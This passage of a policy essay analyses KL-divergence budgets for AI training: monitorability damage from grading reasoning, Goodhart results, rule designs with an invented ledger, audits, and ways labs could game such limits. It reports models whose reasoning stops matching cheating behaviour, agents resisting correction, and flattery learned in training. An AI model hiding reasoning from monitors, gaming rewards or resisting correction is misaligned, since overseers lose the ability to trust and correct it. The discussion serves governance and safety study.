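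By August, Anthropic had become more pessimistic about Mythos Preview. According to thezvi's summary of the risk report, the company believed the exposure had substantially damaged its ability to monitor the model, although it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

The two models with the most exposure, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, were also harder to monitor than Opus 4.8, which had a tenth of Mythos 5's exposure. One would expect this if exposure made models harder to monitor. But the Mythos models are also more capable, and a more capable model may be better at controlling what it writes, regardless of what its graders saw. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported weak evidence that this newer model may also be harder to monitor. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to train the same model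 with and without exposure, which is expensive at this scale.

A model's reasoning can also become less informative even when no grader sees it. Rewarding answers can change how a model reasons, and a model that learns from an earlier model's transcripts can inherit that model's habits. OpenAI's reviewers thought either effect might well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warned activists and company staff against concentrating too much on the grading rule. thezvi thinks that, because of this inheritance, the errors reduce trust in the reasoning of all future Claude models, even if Anthropic has fixed every error. An exposure count for one model would therefore have to include the earlier models it learned from, much as a divergence ledger would.

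A limit on KL divergence may not protect the reasoning either. Golechha, Black and Bloom made a preliminary comparison of two training runs. Both models learned to cheat, but only the one trained with a KL penalty had reasoning that didn't match its behaviour.

### From a budget of zero to 0.1 percent

Anthropic aims to use new controls to reduce exposure to less than 0.1 percent of episodes, according to a news report on Webull. Every model in the August estimates was above that level, and even Opus 4.6 was at twice that level.

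An auditor could check the target by sampling. If 3,000 random episodes contain no exposed reasoning, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 0.1 percent. This check would have a 74 percent chance of missing the earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected 0.01 percent of episodes. That error was concentrated near the end of training, where it may have had more influence on the finished model, so an auditor should probably sample the last stages more heavily. Checking every episode automatically would be better.

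Nobody knows whether 0.1 percent is low enough. It is a reasonable standard for judging whether a company's controls work, but it isn't based on a measured relation between exposure and harm, and the same percentage means more pressure in a longer training run. A divergence budget would initially have the same problem.

A divergence budget would also be harder to enforce than a ban on grading reasoning. Whether a grader received the reasoning is a yes-or-no fact about the laboratory's own software, yet Anthropic failed to notice that this had happened across several models while its stated practice was not to train on reasoning. OpenAI found its own breaches only when it built a tool to search for them. KL divergence is much harder to determine, so a laboratory that adopted a divergence budget would need to measure it automatically from the first training run and keep records complete enough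 for someone to repeat the measurement later. The laboratory would also need those records to notice overruns and meet any duty to disclose them.

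## What a laboratory rule or a regulation could require

No law or published company policy appears to cap a model's divergence from a reference model. Some researchers discard training runs that end too far from the reference model, but they do so to avoid repetitive text, and nobody outside the lab checks whether they do. Anyone who wants a binding rule has to show that a limit on optimization is worth having and say exactly what it applies to.

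### The case for a limit

Maier and colleagues make the strongest general case. They argue that every proxy falls short of what developers want, and that nobody can tell where further optimization starts to do harm until they reach that point.

The argument so far would apply equally to a system that recommends films, but it is more urgent for agents. A system pursuing almost any goal does better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources, so training that rewards success also tends to reward resistance to correction. Once a capable agent is past the breaking point, its developers may be unable to go back, so they would need the limit beforehand.

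The mathematical results on the breaking point are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising however hard one selects on the proxy, so there is no breaking point.

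They also constructed an example of the strong form. The goal averages 1 before selection, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Among options scoring above m, the goal averages roughly 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail for the error. At m = 10, this is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The thinner-tailed error does more damage here, although Maier and colleagues describe the danger as growing with heavier tails. The example supports their view that developers can't tell which case they are in, but it weakens their view that tail thickness mainly determines the outcome, and therefore their reason for treating harm as the likely default.

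In that example the goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish a useless product from a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theoretical results on misspecified objectives typically don't make this distinction. They propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent.

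The same three researchers had already tried to prove that catastrophe follows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and picks whatever plan leads to the best outcome according to a proxy. A robot with an untrained network falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. To keep a very capable agent away from the second result, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

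$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v\,\|\,w)$$

Here v is the lowest acceptable value and w is roughly the value of skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal. The formula treats both as probabilities of a good outcome. p is the average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, using the outcome for which that average is highest.

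With v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. If p is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher, since describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes.

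Their theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, can't be used to predict the reward of others. The requirement would also be much smaller if an agent could nearly always reach a broad group of outcomes, such as those where it stops and asks for help. The result is a serious argument about agents far more capable than their designers, but a poor way to estimate how much preference data today's chatbots need.

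Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help. If a KL penalty holds the agent close to policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment, and the proxy is suitable, some level of optimization pressure produces better results than those policies. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof shows that such a level exists but does not identify it.

### From an unknown breaking point to a number

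Being unable to find the breaking point does not by itself favour any particular cap. Suppose the benefit of training grows with the square root of the divergence, so that 1 nat is worth 1 unit and 100 nats are worth 10. A developer is choosing a cap between 1 and 100 nats and thinks the breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. Crossing it loses L units. Stopping at 1 nat is worth 1, and going to 100 is worth 10 − L. Every cap in between is worse than at least one of these two.

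The developer should therefore optimize fully if L is below 9 and stop at 1 nat if L is above 9. If the breaking point could be as low as 0.01 nats and the loss would be enormous, the cap should be 0.01 nats. The cap depends on a guess about the lowest plausible breaking point and the size of the loss, and the argument for a limit provides neither. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a margin, or using a model too small to be optimized further, but they don't give a figure for either.

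Their argument may also apply too broadly. No proxy is perfect, so the same premises would count against the preference training that made chatbots useful, and against training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can undo most failures of such training by going back to an earlier checkpoint. The argument is strong only for agents capable enough to resist correction, because going back might then be impossible. For those agents, limiting what they may do or control could serve as well as limiting distance.

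Rules that derive the budget from the amount of preference data don't identify when training becomes dangerous. Aouad and colleagues call keeping a trained policy within a preset divergence budget a "consensus recipe" in alignment research, although several leading developers no longer even penalize divergence. The rule that Aouad and colleagues propose estimates when further training stops being worthwhile, which is useful for a developer to know but is not a safety limit.

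### Four designs

The least demanding rule would require each model report to disclose the model's distance from a named reference model at each stage of training. This works if laboratories measure distance in the same way and readers don't mistake the number for a safety score. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* for reporting capability, behaviour under attack and openness about governance separately, and distance would be another separate entry.

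A disclosed distance guarantees very little about harm. If two models are K nats apart on average over some prompts, their rates of harmful answers on those prompts differ by at most √(K/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and reaches 100 at 2 nats, beyond which it rules out nothing. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds that a bound on the prompts used in training doesn't carry over to plain chat.

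If a rule used distance as a trigger, a developer would have to repeat its full safety evaluation once its model had moved past a set distance. This would work only if dangerous changes usually showed up as distance on the chosen prompts and the evaluation could detect them. Distance wouldn't need to be harmful in itself, because a false alarm would lead only to an extra round of tests.

A hard cap would stop training at a set distance unless an authority granted a waiver. It is justified only if training past the cap usually does more harm than good and the authority can recognize the exceptions. This is the hardest design to defend on present evidence, because the distance at which quality peaks varies so much with the reward, the data and the training method.

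The last design would give each source of reward its own budget, with a small one for a reward model trained on little data and a large one for an exact checker. This fits the evidence better than a single cap, because the harm from each nat of movement depends on what the training rewards. But someone would have to judge in advance how reliable each reward is, and then decide how much of the movement each reward caused. There may be no good way to do the second when one training run combines several rewards.

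### One ledger under the four rules

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory takes a thoroughly tested chatbot as its reference and trains it in four stages, measuring average distance per answer on a fixed set of prompts. Under the trigger, the laboratory must run a full evaluation whenever the model has moved more than 10 nats since the last one. The hard cap is 40 nats from the reference. The separate budgets are 10 nats for supervised examples, 8 for reward models trained on human preferences and 50 for automatic checkers.

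| Stage | Nats from previous stage | Nats from reference | Trigger | Hard cap | Separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 4 | 4 | No test | Allowed | Allowed (4 of 10) |
| Preference training | 6 | 12 | Test | Allowed | Allowed (6 of 8) |
| Reasoning training | 30 | 45 | Test | Waiver needed | Allowed (30 of 50) |
| Refresh with a new reward model | 5 | 38 | No test | Allowed | Exceeded (11 of 8) |

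A disclosure rule would make the first three columns public but wouldn't stop any of the training. The other rules give conflicting results for both of the later stages. Reasoning training breaks the hard cap but is well within the budget for automatic checkers. The refresh violates only the separate budgets. It happens to reverse some of the earlier movement, which brings the model back under the cap, and it doesn't set off the trigger because the model has moved only 5 nats since its last test. Someone reading the disclosed figures might mistake the drop from 45 to 38 for an improvement in safety.

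Even that objection depends on how the rule defines a source. The 11 nats are a bookkeeping total, since successive divergences don't add up to a true distance. If the new reward model counts as a new source with its own 8 nats, the refresh is allowed. The experiments on iterated training partly support that reading, because fresh reward models let policies move further before quality collapsed.

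Suppose the refresh taught the model to flatter its users. Neither the trigger nor the cap would catch this. If instead a flawed checker led reasoning training to teach the model to cheat, the separate budgets would allow it, but the trigger would at least require a test. The trigger seems the best starting point because its mistakes do the least harm. A laboratory could cover the refresh case by also testing whenever it introduces a new reward, whatever the distance.

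### What an auditor would need

An auditor has to know that the reference model is the right one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a developer can easily fake a training record by declaring that training began from the finished model. The same trick would defeat a divergence budget, because a laboratory could present a heavily optimized model as its reference and report a divergence near zero. To prevent this, the laboratory could deposit the reference model with an outside custodian before training starts, along with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

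The auditor also needs probabilities from both models for the same text, so an interface that reports them only for text the model has just generated is not enough. The auditor should also set the temperature and answer length.

The prompts should stay fixed so that figures are comparable from year to year, but some of them should be secret. A developer who knows all the prompts can penalize divergence on those alone and leave the model free to change everywhere else. If a model is 3 nats from its reference on the public prompts and 15 on similar secret ones, the auditor has good reason to suspect the developer of doing this. Secret prompts may not stay secret once they pass through the developer's servers, so the auditor should run both models on separate machines or replace the prompts regularly.

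Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The cost figures are their own loose estimates, and the last column applies their levels to a divergence budget:

| Level | Duration | Cost | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | The distance between the models the company supplies |
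| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Also that the company deploys the model it submitted, and that sampled logs fit its account |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Also that no major training run is missing |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Also that the company isn't hiding even fairly small runs |

The first level already includes access to several checkpoints and their token scores, so an auditor could estimate distances today. But at that level the auditor relies on the company's account of how it trained the models. A ledger that omitted a training stage would pass at the first level and might pass at the second. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

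### Checking that the training happened as claimed

A model's distance from the reference measures only the result of training. Separate budgets also depend on how the model was trained, so checking them requires the training record.

An auditor can repeat a few steps of training from a saved checkpoint and a recorded sequence of data, and get nearly the same result. The auditor can't simply repeat the whole run, though. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs from different random starting points end with different, equally valid parameters. Choi and colleagues calculate that a government repeating every run would also need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

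Checking stretches at random works well against large frauds. If a laboratory has faked 20 of 100 stretches, an auditor who repeats 13 of them has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If it has faked only one, the chance is 13 percent, and one stretch may be enough to add a bad reward.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less computation. Language models fit their most recent training data unusually well for a while, so each checkpoint should do best, relative to unseen text, on the data that came just before it. The test can check every stretch of training, and their methods can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation training requires. They tested it on GPT-2 and the small Pythia models, which learned to predict text, so it may not work for reinforcement learning. They don't claim that their methods can withstand every attack.

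*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a log for reinforcement learning that records every action and update. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. An early version also fingerprinted irrelevant labels, which made identical updates look different. The log can't show whether whoever wrote it was honest at the time. The study covered only two environments.

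*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements about data, code, settings and logs, each tied to the exact model file. A laboratory could sign its divergence figures the same way. The signature would stop the laboratory from attaching the figures to a different model later, but the figures could still be wrong.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else, might eventually do better. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called ZkAudit in which a developer commits to its data and model, proves that training on the data produced the model, and later answers an auditor's questions about both. The auditor could ask how far the model is from a deposited reference. According to the survey, proofs of training are still at the prototype stage. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists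 a simpler task, verifying what data a model learned from, as unsolved.

### A precedent in copyright

Copyright researchers have already proposed a test based on divergence from a safe model. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues call a model "near access-free" if, for every protected work, its outputs stay within k bits of those of a model that never had access to that work. They hoped this would help lawyers and courts turn some disputes into questions with numerical answers.

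With k = 10 and the stricter, worst-case measure of divergence, copying is at most 1,024 times as likely as it would be by coincidence. Vyas and colleagues leave the value of k open and expect it to differ between types of work, such as poems and images. To get safe models, they split the training data so that each work falls in only one half, then train a model on each half, so one of the two models is always trained without any particular work. They then combine the two models so that the result stays close to both. If the two models' output distributions overlap by half, the combined model is within 1 bit of each, and if they overlap by a thousandth, it is within 10 bits.

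The legal objections are serious. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) reasons that a model with k = 0 is identical to the safe model and so doesn't infringe. But Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, quoted in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, answer that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that tests of this kind are too broad and too narrow. For example, a model that never saw a novel may still have learned its wording from another text that quotes it.

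The test also faces technical objections. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that, with a sufficiently contrived training method, a prompt that states only a work's ideas can make a near access-free model reproduce the work word for word. Combining many responses can also defeat the test, however small k is. The test also requires removing every copy and derivative of a work from the safe model's data, which critics consider infeasible for huge pretraining datasets.

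A divergence budget would have most of these problems without the test's main advantage. A copyright reference is safe because its developer left out certain data, and an auditor can at least try to check that omission. Nobody can list the data whose removal would make a model safe in general, so trust in a safety reference has to come from testing.

### Who certifies the reference

The developer knows the reference model best but gains the most from approving it. A regulator would be more independent but might lack the expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose accredited private auditors, supervised by a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. This arrangement seems reasonable for approving reference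 models too, though no such body exists yet for AI.

Certification can cover only the harms that testing can find. A certifier might attest that the model rarely helps with a list of dangerous requests, but could hardly guarantee that it causes a disaster less than once in a billion outputs. The certificate should also lapse when new evidence appears, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings. If ten later models had budgets measured from the same reference, a fault in that reference would put all ten in doubt.

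### Gaming and cost

A laboratory could comply with a divergence budget and still optimize as hard as before. It could optimize a teacher model heavily, then distil the result into a student whose own recorded divergence is small. It could shape the pretraining data before there is a reference model to measure divergence from, or select among outputs after the audit. If each reward had its own budget, the laboratory could attribute divergence to whichever reward had the most budget left. A rule that exempted safety training would give laboratories an incentive to describe more of their training as safety work.

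Without such an exemption, however, a cap could hinder training that makes models safer. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trained chatbots to resist harmful requests under KL penalties of different strengths. With the weakest penalty, the model resisted 99.7 percent of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a programming test. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, it resisted only 93.6 percent. With a penalty in between, it resisted 98.3 percent and had the best general abilities. The researchers had to try several settings to find that balance.

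No one seems to have measured how much a divergence rule would disadvantage a company against its competitors, but the effect clearly depends on the rule's design. In the invented ledger, the hard cap blocks part of the reasoning training, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how valuable such training can be. A rival not subject to the rule could sell a better model. The trigger requires two tests, which would cost about $0.6 million to $1.2 million at the lowest level of assurance. For a leading developer, the delay would probably matter more than the money, because each test takes at least a few weeks. For a small company, the cost could be prohibitive, so a regulator might apply the trigger only above a compute threshold.

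Publishing a stage-by-stage ledger would give competitors clues about how much reinforcement learning a company does, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The company could instead give the full ledger to an auditor and publish only the distance from the reference and the date of the last full evaluation. Outsiders could then see whether a test was overdue, though they would have to trust the auditor about everything else.
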